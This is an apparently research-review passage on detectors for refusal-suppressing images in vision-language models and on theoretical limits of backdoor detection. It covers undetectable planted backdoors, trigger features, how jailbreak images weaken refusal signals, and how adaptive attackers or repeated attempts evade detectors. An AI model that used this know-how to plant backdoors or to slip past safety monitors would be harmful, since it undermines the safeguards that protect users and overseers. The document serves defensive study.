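Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, needed only a few attack examples because they looked for the model's own tendency to refuse. They collected replies to harmful queries with pictures and listed the words typical of refusals. They then added related words that ranked among the five most probable tokens at any layer. The final list has 20 tokens, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "deadly". A vector r has a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for the rest of the vocabulary.

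HiddenDetect takes the model's final conversion of activations into token scores, W, applies it to the activation hₗ at every layer l, and measures how well the scores match the list:

Fₗ = cos(Whₗ, r)

Jiang and colleagues used six safe and six unsafe example prompts to choose which layers to use. They calculated the average gap in F between the two groups at each layer, and kept the range from the first to the last layer where the gap was larger than at the model's final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this gave layers 16 to 29. The detector's score is the area under the curve of F across these layers, and a high score indicates an unsafe query. Computing the score takes one pass through the model, without generating a reply.

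Detection depends heavily on which layers are used. In a separate test on FigStep, a benchmark of harmful requests written into images, AUROC was 0.83 with the chosen layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 with all layers except the chosen ones.

The main results cover FigStep images and MM-SafetyBench, whose images show a harmful subject as a picture, as text, or as both. The safe queries came from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about pictures. The table gives the AUROC.

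| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.910 | 0.764 |

Both the request and the picture differ between the unsafe and safe queries, so these figures could reflect the harmful request, the visible text or the generated pictures. The word list also suggests that they reflect the request, since "criminal" and "deadly" describe danger more than refusal. None of the pictures is a harmless-looking image that suppresses refusals.

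Jiang and colleagues compared HiddenDetect with MirrorCheck and CIDER, which check the picture itself. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes both procedures. MirrorCheck writes a caption for the image, generates a new picture from the caption and uses CLIP to compare the two. CIDER removes noise from the image and measures how much its similarity to the text changes. In the comparison on LLaVA, MirrorCheck had AUROCs of 0.860 and 0.725 on the two benchmarks and CIDER had 0.850 and 0.713, all close to JailGuard's scores. These results are weak evidence of how the detectors would handle a perturbed photograph, because the harmful content in the benchmark images is meant to be visible.

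### When the image suppresses the signal too

HiddenDetect flags queries that produce a strong refusal signal, but a refusal-suppressing image might work by weakening that signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary queries score 0.10, harmful requests score 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20. An image that lowers a harmful request's score to 0.15 would get the model to answer and keep the query below the threshold, and stronger suppression would make the query look even safer.

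Some of Jiang and colleagues' own measurements support this worry. Jailbreak queries produced a weaker refusal signal than direct versions of the same requests, and the signal peaked in later layers, especially with generated pictures. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak was late, and in the final layer many malicious queries had lower refusal scores than harmless ones. The intermediate layers still separated malicious from harmless queries well enough to give the AUROCs above, so the suppression was incomplete in those attacks. Zou and colleagues' measurements, in which pictures moved harmful requests towards safe ones, support the same worry.

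Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They examined five open VLMs, from LLaVA-1.5-7B to Pixtral-12B, at an early, a middle and a late layer. For each model, they selected harmful requests that it refused as text, then ran each request with no image, with a benign image and with a jailbreak image. RADAR also covers the same request with both kinds of image.

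Adding either kind of image moved the activations in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity between the average shifts was between 0.75 and 0.99 in all 15 combinations of model and layer. The benign image's shift also overlapped with a direction computed from refused and answered text requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.17 to 0.65. Yin and colleagues interpret this overlap as movement from refusal towards compliance. A detector that flagged every query with a shift in this direction would therefore also flag queries containing ordinary photographs.

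The size of the shift was more informative. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak images moved the activations further than benign ones did, and a probe separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.988. In 12 of the 15 combinations, a probe that used only the position along the shared direction did better than one that used everything else. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that answered harmful requests occupy a separate region. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that hidden states across the layers also distinguished jailbreak prompts from benign ones in text-only models.

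Yin and colleagues also tested whether the shift causes the loss of refusals. In the same layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they subtracted the average benign-image direction from the activations of queries with jailbreak images. This raised the refusal rate from 15.9% to 61.9%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left the rate at 15.9%.

These rates come from a search for refusal words at the first step of the reply. With the jailbreak images, the word search found refusal rates of 11% to 32%, but a language model judging the replies found rates of 81% to 95%. Removing the shift raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points under the word search and 8 under the language model's judgments. It is fairly certain that removing the shift increases refusals, but many of the jailbreaks counted as successful may not have suppressed them. The images also came from benchmarks such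 as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, where the picture often conveys the harmful content.

This evidence makes the worry serious for detectors that flag a query only when a refusal signal appears, and less serious for those that measure what the image has changed, as NEARSIDE does. A defender could also run the request with and without the image and use the drop in the refusal signal as the score, though this requires a second pass. Stronger suppression would then make the query look more suspicious. But innocent-looking images may cause only a small shift, and none of the studies here tested this score on them.

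Such a detector would need to be calibrated separately for each model. The image directions of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions, were almost at right angles to each other. Using one model's direction in the other restored essentially no refusals.

### Measuring distance from unsafe concepts

A company that rents a model cannot see its activations, so any detector it uses must work without them. In *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a detector that runs entirely outside the protected model and needs no attack examples for training.

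GPT-4o first turns written content policies into lists of unsafe concepts, 40 for each category of harm. For privacy violations, these include tracking pixels and data breaches. CLIP converts the concepts to vectors, which form a memory P. When a query arrives, CLIP also encodes its text and its image, and the detector calculates how similar each is to every concept:

z = softmax(E(S) · Pᵀ / √d)

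S is the text or the image, E(S) is its CLIP vector and d is the number of dimensions. The detector joins the two lists of similarities and passes them to an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder trains only on safe queries, so it should rebuild their patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector uses the rebuilding error as its score and raises an alarm when the error is large.

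JailDAM also updates its memory during use. For each update, the detector finds the stored concepts most similar to the input, subtracts their weighted average from the input's vector, and replaces the least-used concept with the remainder. According to the paper's text, an update happens when the input matches the memory strongly, but according to its overview figure, it happens when the match is weak.

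The overall AUROC on three jailbreak benchmarks, again with MM-Vet as the safe queries, was 0.955. Without updates, it was 0.90 on MM-SafetyBench, 0.84 on FigStep and 0.85 on JailBreakV-28K. With updates, it was 0.95, 0.96 and 0.95 in the main results, but 0.94 on FigStep and 0.87 on JailBreakV-28K in the experiment on updating, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit might also shrink in ordinary traffic, where nearly all the new memories would come from harmless uploads.

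Training the detector took 15 minutes, and it checked queries about 60 times faster than the next-fastest detector in the comparison. When Nian and colleagues retested older methods, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.83 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.58 on FigStep with LLaVA-1.6-7B. Jiang and colleagues had reported 0.997 and 0.846 for a model of the same version and size, using safe queries from the same source. With the 13-billion-parameter version, the FigStep score rose to 0.86. JailGuard scored 0.48 overall. Differences this large suggest that the choice of examples and settings affects the results about as much as the choice of detector.

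Nian and colleagues limit their detector, JailDAM, to attacks that hide a harmful prompt in the visible structure of an image, and leave perturbations to other defences. When the harmful request is in the text and the photograph looks harmless, JailDAM might well flag the query, but probably because of the text. In that case it would flag the same text with any other photograph, so it could block the query without identifying the image as an attack.

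### A detector from 2026

The most recent results come from Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*. Their detector compares each query with a large library of labelled examples. It records the activation at the last input position in each of a range of layers, finds the k most similar library examples there, and calculates the share that are malicious:

p̄ = average over layers of (malicious neighbours / k)

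SALLIE classifies the query as malicious if p̄ reaches a threshold. This takes one pass through the model, which doesn't have to generate a reply. The library holds about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, so SALLIE depends far more on known attacks than HiddenDetect does.

Azov and colleagues tested small open models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. On images sent to Phi-3.5-vision, SALLIE had an F1 of 0.99 and no false positives. RCS-KCD, a related detector that first learns a projection of the activations, had an F1 of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, asked to classify the inputs without examples, had an F1 of 0.54.

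The threshold needs adjusting for each model. On Gemma-4-E2B, which was not used to choose the other settings, F1 on images was 0.68 with the shared threshold and 0.98 after recalibration. A defender would need labelled attacks for recalibration as well.

SALLIE's near-perfect score again comes mainly from images with visible text. The jailbreak images are from FigStep, and many of the others contain instructions the researchers rendered as text. The benign images come from visual question-answering benchmarks. The style of the rendered text was new to the detector, which makes the test harder. But the comparison still doesn't pair the same request with a benign image.

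| Detector | Work per query | Attack examples needed | Attack images tested | Same request with a benign image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Eight replies | Yes, to tune it | Half perturbed, half visible text | No |
| NEARSIDE | One pass, 0.14 seconds | 500 pairs | Perturbed photographs | Yes |
| HiddenDetect | One pass | Six | Visible text and harmful pictures | No |
| JailDAM | CLIP and a small network | None | Harmful prompts in visible form | No |
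| SALLIE | One pass | About 20,000 | Mainly visible text | No |

NEARSIDE is the only detector in the table with a test that isolates the image's effect by keeping the request fixed. None of the test sets described here pairs the suspect image with a harmless request, so the full control still needs to be run. RADAR would be a convenient place to start, since a tester would only need to add ordinary questions to its existing perturbed photographs.

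### What a 1% false alarm rate means in practice

Even a detector that passed the complete control could be hard to use, because refusal-suppressing images are probably rare. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of every million uploaded images suppress refusals, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 9.5 correct alarms on average and about 10,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

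(0.95 · 10) / (0.95 · 10 + 0.01 · 999,990) ≈ 0.00095

or about 1 in 1,000. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

The published test sets are too small to establish such a rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign queries, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A tester would need around 300,000 benign queries without a false alarm to support a rate of 1 in 100,000. SALLIE raised no false alarms in its test, but the test set has only about 1,000 benign queries, and only some of them include images. Even if all of them did, SALLIE's true rate could be as high as about 3,000 false alarms per million uploads.

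Checking only the images that arrive with harmful requests would improve these odds. Suppose a text filter picks out 1,000 harmful requests per million, including all 10 that come with a refusal-suppressing image. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the image detector would raise about 9.5 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones. The relevant false alarm rate is the one for harmful requests with ordinary photographs, which RADAR measures directly. NEARSIDE's rate varied from 0% to 9.4%, and at 9.4% it would raise about 93 false alarms.

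A service with such a filter could also refuse all 1,000 requests without examining any images. The image detector would still help it find the images that suppress refusals and recognise them when they return with requests that the filter misses. A behavioural test could confirm the detector's findings. Detecting a drop in refusals from 90% to 80% would take about 7,600 replies with the flagged images for the 20 or so alarms left after filtering, compared with about 1.3 million for two-stage testing of the 10,000 alarms from unfiltered traffic.

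## Limits on any detector

Better data or a better threshold might fix many of the detection failures described so far, but several theoretical results describe failures that neither can fix. Each result depends on assumptions about the attacker, the model or the data. Most are proofs about classifiers, so it takes a separate argument to show how far they apply to refusals.

### Planted triggers and natural features

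Activation clustering and the spectral signature test treat poisoned examples as outliers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this can't work in general because a trigger is one more feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every altered picture was fairly plausible and still correctly labelled "cat", but classifiers trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever something else wore a hat.

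An attacker can choose any feature as a trigger, and the same feature could occur in clean data with the same labels. Nobody has a precise description of clean image data that would rule this out. The same dataset could therefore be clean or poisoned, and no test of the dataset can distinguish the two cases. Triggers also occur without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", and *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor. An accidental trigger for compliance could arise in the same way, for instance if photographs of laboratories usually accompanied detailed chemistry answers in a VLM's training data.

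Every detector therefore needs an assumption about the attack or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature such as "contains a hat", let g(k) be the model's average confidence in the given label, measured on examples that have the feature but were left out of training, when k examples with the feature were in the training set. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

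s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if adding one training example that contains it greatly improves the model's performance on other examples with that feature. A rare dog breed is a strong feature in this sense, while grass is a weak one because photographs of it are already common. A working backdoor trigger must be strong at some number k of poisoned examples, because it has no effect when there are none and works when there are enough. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for flagging the planted one first.

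To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small classifiers for each test, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. Poisoned examples should reinforce one another, so the detector looks for groups of examples that most strongly influence each other. It then removes the 10% of examples that appear most often in these groups (20% in setting 2) and trains a new model.

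The table gives the retrained models' accuracy, in percent, on images with the trigger. ISPL is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones.

| Setting: labels and share of poison | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signature | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong, 1.5% | 20 | 20 | 31 | 20 | 86 | 85 |
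| 2: wrong, 5% | 13 | 13 | 14 | – | 86 | 83 |
| 3: wrong, 1.5% | 50 | 49 | 78 | 45 | 86 | 84 |
| 4: wrong, 5% | 11 | 11 | 13 | – | 85 | 84 |
| 5: correct, 1.5% | 76 | 83 | 85 | 81 | 86 | 84 |
| 6: correct, 5% | 42 | 51 | 86 | 51 | 86 | 85 |
| 7: correct, 5% | 72 | 73 | 83 | 77 | 82 | 84 |
| 8: correct, 10% | 52 | 57 | 72 | 52 | 71 | 85 |

The new detector worked in every setting, though ISPL was about as good or slightly better in all but the last. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two to three points. If 1.5% of the data is poisoned and 10% is removed, at least 85% of the removed examples are clean.

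Setting 2 shows how the assumption can fail. Subsets containing half of the dataset already had so many poisoned examples that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know.

They also prove that, if the assumption holds and the influence estimates are accurate enough, the best group consists of exactly the poisoned examples. Finding that group is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so they used an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover. According to *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), no known defence before it had both a guaranteed detection rate and a known polynomial running time. Few defenders could use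 even the approximate method on a VLM, because it requires fine-tuning the model thousands of times.

The argument is much weaker against a behavioural test. A defender who already has a suspect image can measure whether it lowers refusals without knowing whether anyone planted the effect. Without further assumptions, however, the defender can't find every such image from the training data or prove that someone planted the effect.

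### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an altered image is closely related to classifying it correctly despite the alteration, even though detection seems easier.

The theorem concerns a classifier that can also reject an input as suspicious. It holds for any measure of distance between images that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The classifier fails on an image if it rejects or misclassifies the original, or if it accepts and misclassifies any altered version within distance ε. If it fails on a share β of images, then there is a classifier without the option to reject that fails on at most a share β of images for alterations up to ε/2.

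The second classifier handles a possibly altered image x̂ in two steps:

1. Run the original classifier on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

If x̂ is within ε/2 of x, the search can always succeed, because x itself is in range and the original classifier accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but x′ can't be far from x:

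d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The original classifier correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance, so the label of x′ is correct too. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect two errors can correct one.

The search in the second step is far too slow for a real neural network, so the theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. But it can be used to check published claims, because the slow classifier needs no extra training data and researchers know of no way to make a classifier robust with more computing time alone. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45,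 where the best known classifier reached 30%.

The theorem is about classification, but a simpler version holds for refusals. Some harmful requests are stated fully in the text, so the model should refuse them whatever the image shows. Suppose that, for one such request, every alteration of the image up to distance ε either leaves the model refusing or triggers a detector's alarm. A service that also refuses whenever there is an alarm will then refuse in every case, at the full distance ε and without any search. It will also refuse some harmless requests that come with flagged images. Building a detector that no small alteration can evade is therefore at least as hard as building a service whose refusals no small alteration can suppress, and claims to have built either deserve the same scepticism.

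This reasoning covers only optimised perturbations within a stated distance. It doesn't apply to ordinary photographs that lower refusals, because they aren't slightly altered versions of other images. Tramèr's proof also doesn't cover patches, because their usual measure, the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

Other results for classifiers may not extend to models that write text. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that every learnable classification task has either one attack that fools all defenders with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power, or a defence that withstands all attackers who are weaker by the same margin. The paper also constructs a task with many valid answers that has neither when the gap in computing power is slightly smaller.

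In that case, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input is stronger than any fixed model the defender could publish. This gives some theoretical support to detectors that do extra computation on each query, as JailGuard does with its eight replies. But the task is artificial and the proof depends on several cryptographic assumptions, so the result shows only that such an advantage is possible.

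### Filtering data and training a robust model

Manoj and Blum (2021) prove a similar link for training data in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They show that a solution to either of two tasks gives a solution to the other. The first task is to filter out enough poisoned examples that robust training on the rest produces a classifier no trigger can fool. The second is to obtain such a classifier from the poisoned data by any method.

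Turning a filter into a robust classifier requires that poison make up at most a third of the data and that the filter keep nearly all the clean examples. In the other direction, a training method that tolerates a share 2α of poison yields a filter for data with a share α of poison, if α is at most one sixth. If this equivalence held for VLMs, a defender couldn't avoid the difficulty of filtering by switching to robust training, or the reverse.

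The assumptions behind this result are demanding for a VLM, although Huang and colleagues, who developed the local outlier tests for CLIP, describe them as mild. The proof covers two classes and requires the defender to know the full set of possible triggers, though not which one the attacker chose. It also assumes that no trigger changes the correct answer, which holds for a refusal-suppressing image because the whole request is in the text. The two tasks are equally hard in computing time only if the defender can efficiently train against the worst trigger in the set.

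Under these assumptions, training can also reveal that the data is poisoned. With enough poison, no model can fit every label while resisting every trigger in the set, so the training error stays high. The defender still has to find the poisoned examples.

Manoj and Blum also show when a backdoor is possible. Their measure, memorization capacity, counts how many separate groups of unusual inputs a type of model can label arbitrarily while labelling all ordinary inputs correctly. If the capacity for the permitted triggers is zero, no backdoor of this kind can succeed. If it is at least one, some trigger works, and the number of poisoned examples it needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. VLMs have billions of parameters, so they probably have plenty of spare capacity.

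### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The strongest negative results come from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time can tell the model from an honestly trained one.

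Their first construction can backdoor any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. This guarantee holds only against an examiner who can query the model but not read its weights, since someone who reads them might notice the signature check.

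Two further constructions hide a backdoor even from an examiner who sees all the weights and the training data. They apply to small networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest company uses the correct data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this kind of guarantee to networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models, which means rewriting them so that nobody can follow how they work. It also adapts the technique to language models.

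| Model | What the examiner can see | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Replies to queries | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| One hidden layer, random cosine features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer, random ReLU features | Weights and training data | Finding a hidden sparse pattern in random data is hard |
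| Any network, then obfuscated | Obfuscated weights | Hard-to-reverse functions and secure obfuscation exist |

The spectral signature test and SPECTRE can't find the backdoor in the cosine networks, because a test that did would also solve lattice problems whose difficulty modern encryption relies on. Assuming these problems are hard is safe by the standards of computer security. The results are less informative about the cases most VLM defenders care about.

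The undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues require an attacker who controls the training process. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset has much less power, and they say the success of spectral defences suggests that data poisoning probably can't produce backdoors that are undetectable in their sense. It is also an open question whether their backdoors in random features would survive the training of a VLM, which has dozens of layers whose weights change throughout. Their signature backdoor can survive it, because any network can be rewritten so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged, but a model that fine-tuning can't change at all should make its new owner suspicious.

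The proofs also concern a defender who has not yet seen the backdoor in use. Once an attacker sends a triggering image with a harmful request, the defender can read the reply and run a behavioural test on the image. One such input is enough to reveal the trigger for the random-feature backdoors. But seeing one triggering input for the signature backdoor doesn't help anyone predict the next, so blocking the first image would give little protection.

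*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that some language models can be given disguised harmful prompts that no input-time filter can reject if it runs much faster than the model. The proof constructs such a model for this purpose and does not show how common these models are. The result is a reason for caution about small external filters, such as the kind JailDAM uses. It does not apply to detectors such as NEARSIDE, which use activations from a full pass through the model, because they do too much computation.

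### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses handwashing, which removes germs you can't see, to explain how a defender could remove an undetectable backdoor.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user never learns which inputs were faulty.

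The same approach works for a model if the true answers are close to a linear function of the input. To label a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through it, then extrapolates from the two answers. A backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect the random points. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions n, although errors can grow by a factor proportional to n. The paper has similar methods for polynomials and for a family of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

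These methods assume nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor. They do require the model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a random sample, and the true answers to have a particular form. The second condition is the obstacle for VLMs, because whether a model should refuse a given picture and question is not a simple function of pixel values. Christiano and colleagues studied a stricter version, in which the defender must recover the original model's answer, and proved that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

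Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers needs weaker assumptions about the true labels, but it removes a backdoor only if the trigger is small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger, and the noise needed to remove that trigger may ruin the model's ordinary answers.

If the whole harmful request is in the text, the correct decision doesn't depend on the image, so the service could run the request again with no image, or with several random photographs, and refuse if the model usually refuses. This would work against planted triggers, optimised perturbations and ordinary pictures without identifying any of them. It would also disable a trigger that needs both an image and a phrase.

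None of the studies described here tests this defence. It can't stop requests that the model answers even without the image, as LLaVA-1.5-7B often does. It would also cause mistaken refusals when a question makes sense only with its picture, such as "How do I get rid of this?" The replacement image matters too, since even a blank square can change how often a model refuses.

### Testing against attackers who know the detector

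Khaddaj and colleagues point out that attackers who knew a detector relied on latent separability have defeated it. A test on a fixed set of attacks therefore measures how well a detector works against people who aren't trying to evade it. Tramèr gives such testing as a main reason for the implausible claims he found. Most of the papers showed that their detector caught certain attacks and concluded that it would catch all attacks, but other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

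A sound evaluation should state what the attacker knows, what the attacker controls (the data, the training process or only the image) and how much the image may change. It should test attackers who try to evade the detector and obtain a harmful answer at the same time. It should also check that the limit on changes is not too loose. One detector for handwritten digits was claimed to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Changes that large can turn one digit into another. For refusals, the equivalent check is whether people still find the altered images innocuous.

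The results should include false positive and false negative rates at a threshold chosen before the test. A single AUROC isn't enough, because it doesn't show how often the whole system fails. Tramèr uses a simple upper bound:

failure rate ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + model's own error rate

On LLaVA with the HH-RLHF requests, NEARSIDE wrongly flagged 9.4% of the original photographs and missed 21.8% of the perturbed ones. The pairs excluded cases where the model gave a harmful reply to the original, so the system would fail on at most 31.2% of them, the sum of the two error rates. But the researchers selected the perturbations for their effect on the model, so this bound doesn't apply to perturbations also designed to evade NEARSIDE.

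An attacker's chance of getting past a detector also grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of an attacker's images and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try 20 images has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one past it. An evaluation that reports only the 95% catch rate would make the service look much safer than it is.

### Careless and unaware attackers

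Many people who use a refusal-suppressing image will not have designed it and may not know that a detector exists. Someone who copies an image from a forum can't easily adapt it, so results on fixed attacks are a reasonable guide to how a detector will perform against them. Other triggers are accidental, such as the birthday-cake pictures in CC3M, which stood out in a local outlier test because nobody had tried to hide them.

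A detector can also make attacks less effective when the attacker knows about it. For example, evading DECREE made Feng and colleagues' backdoor much less reliable. This result comes from one encoder and one evasion method, and a more skilful attacker might lose less reliability.

The defender also learns from failed attempts. In the example with 20 images, about 19 would set off an alarm. If the service suspended the account after three alarms, the attacker's chance of getting an image through would drop from 64% to 14%. An attacker with many accounts could get around this limit, but it would probably stop someone who had merely found the images online.
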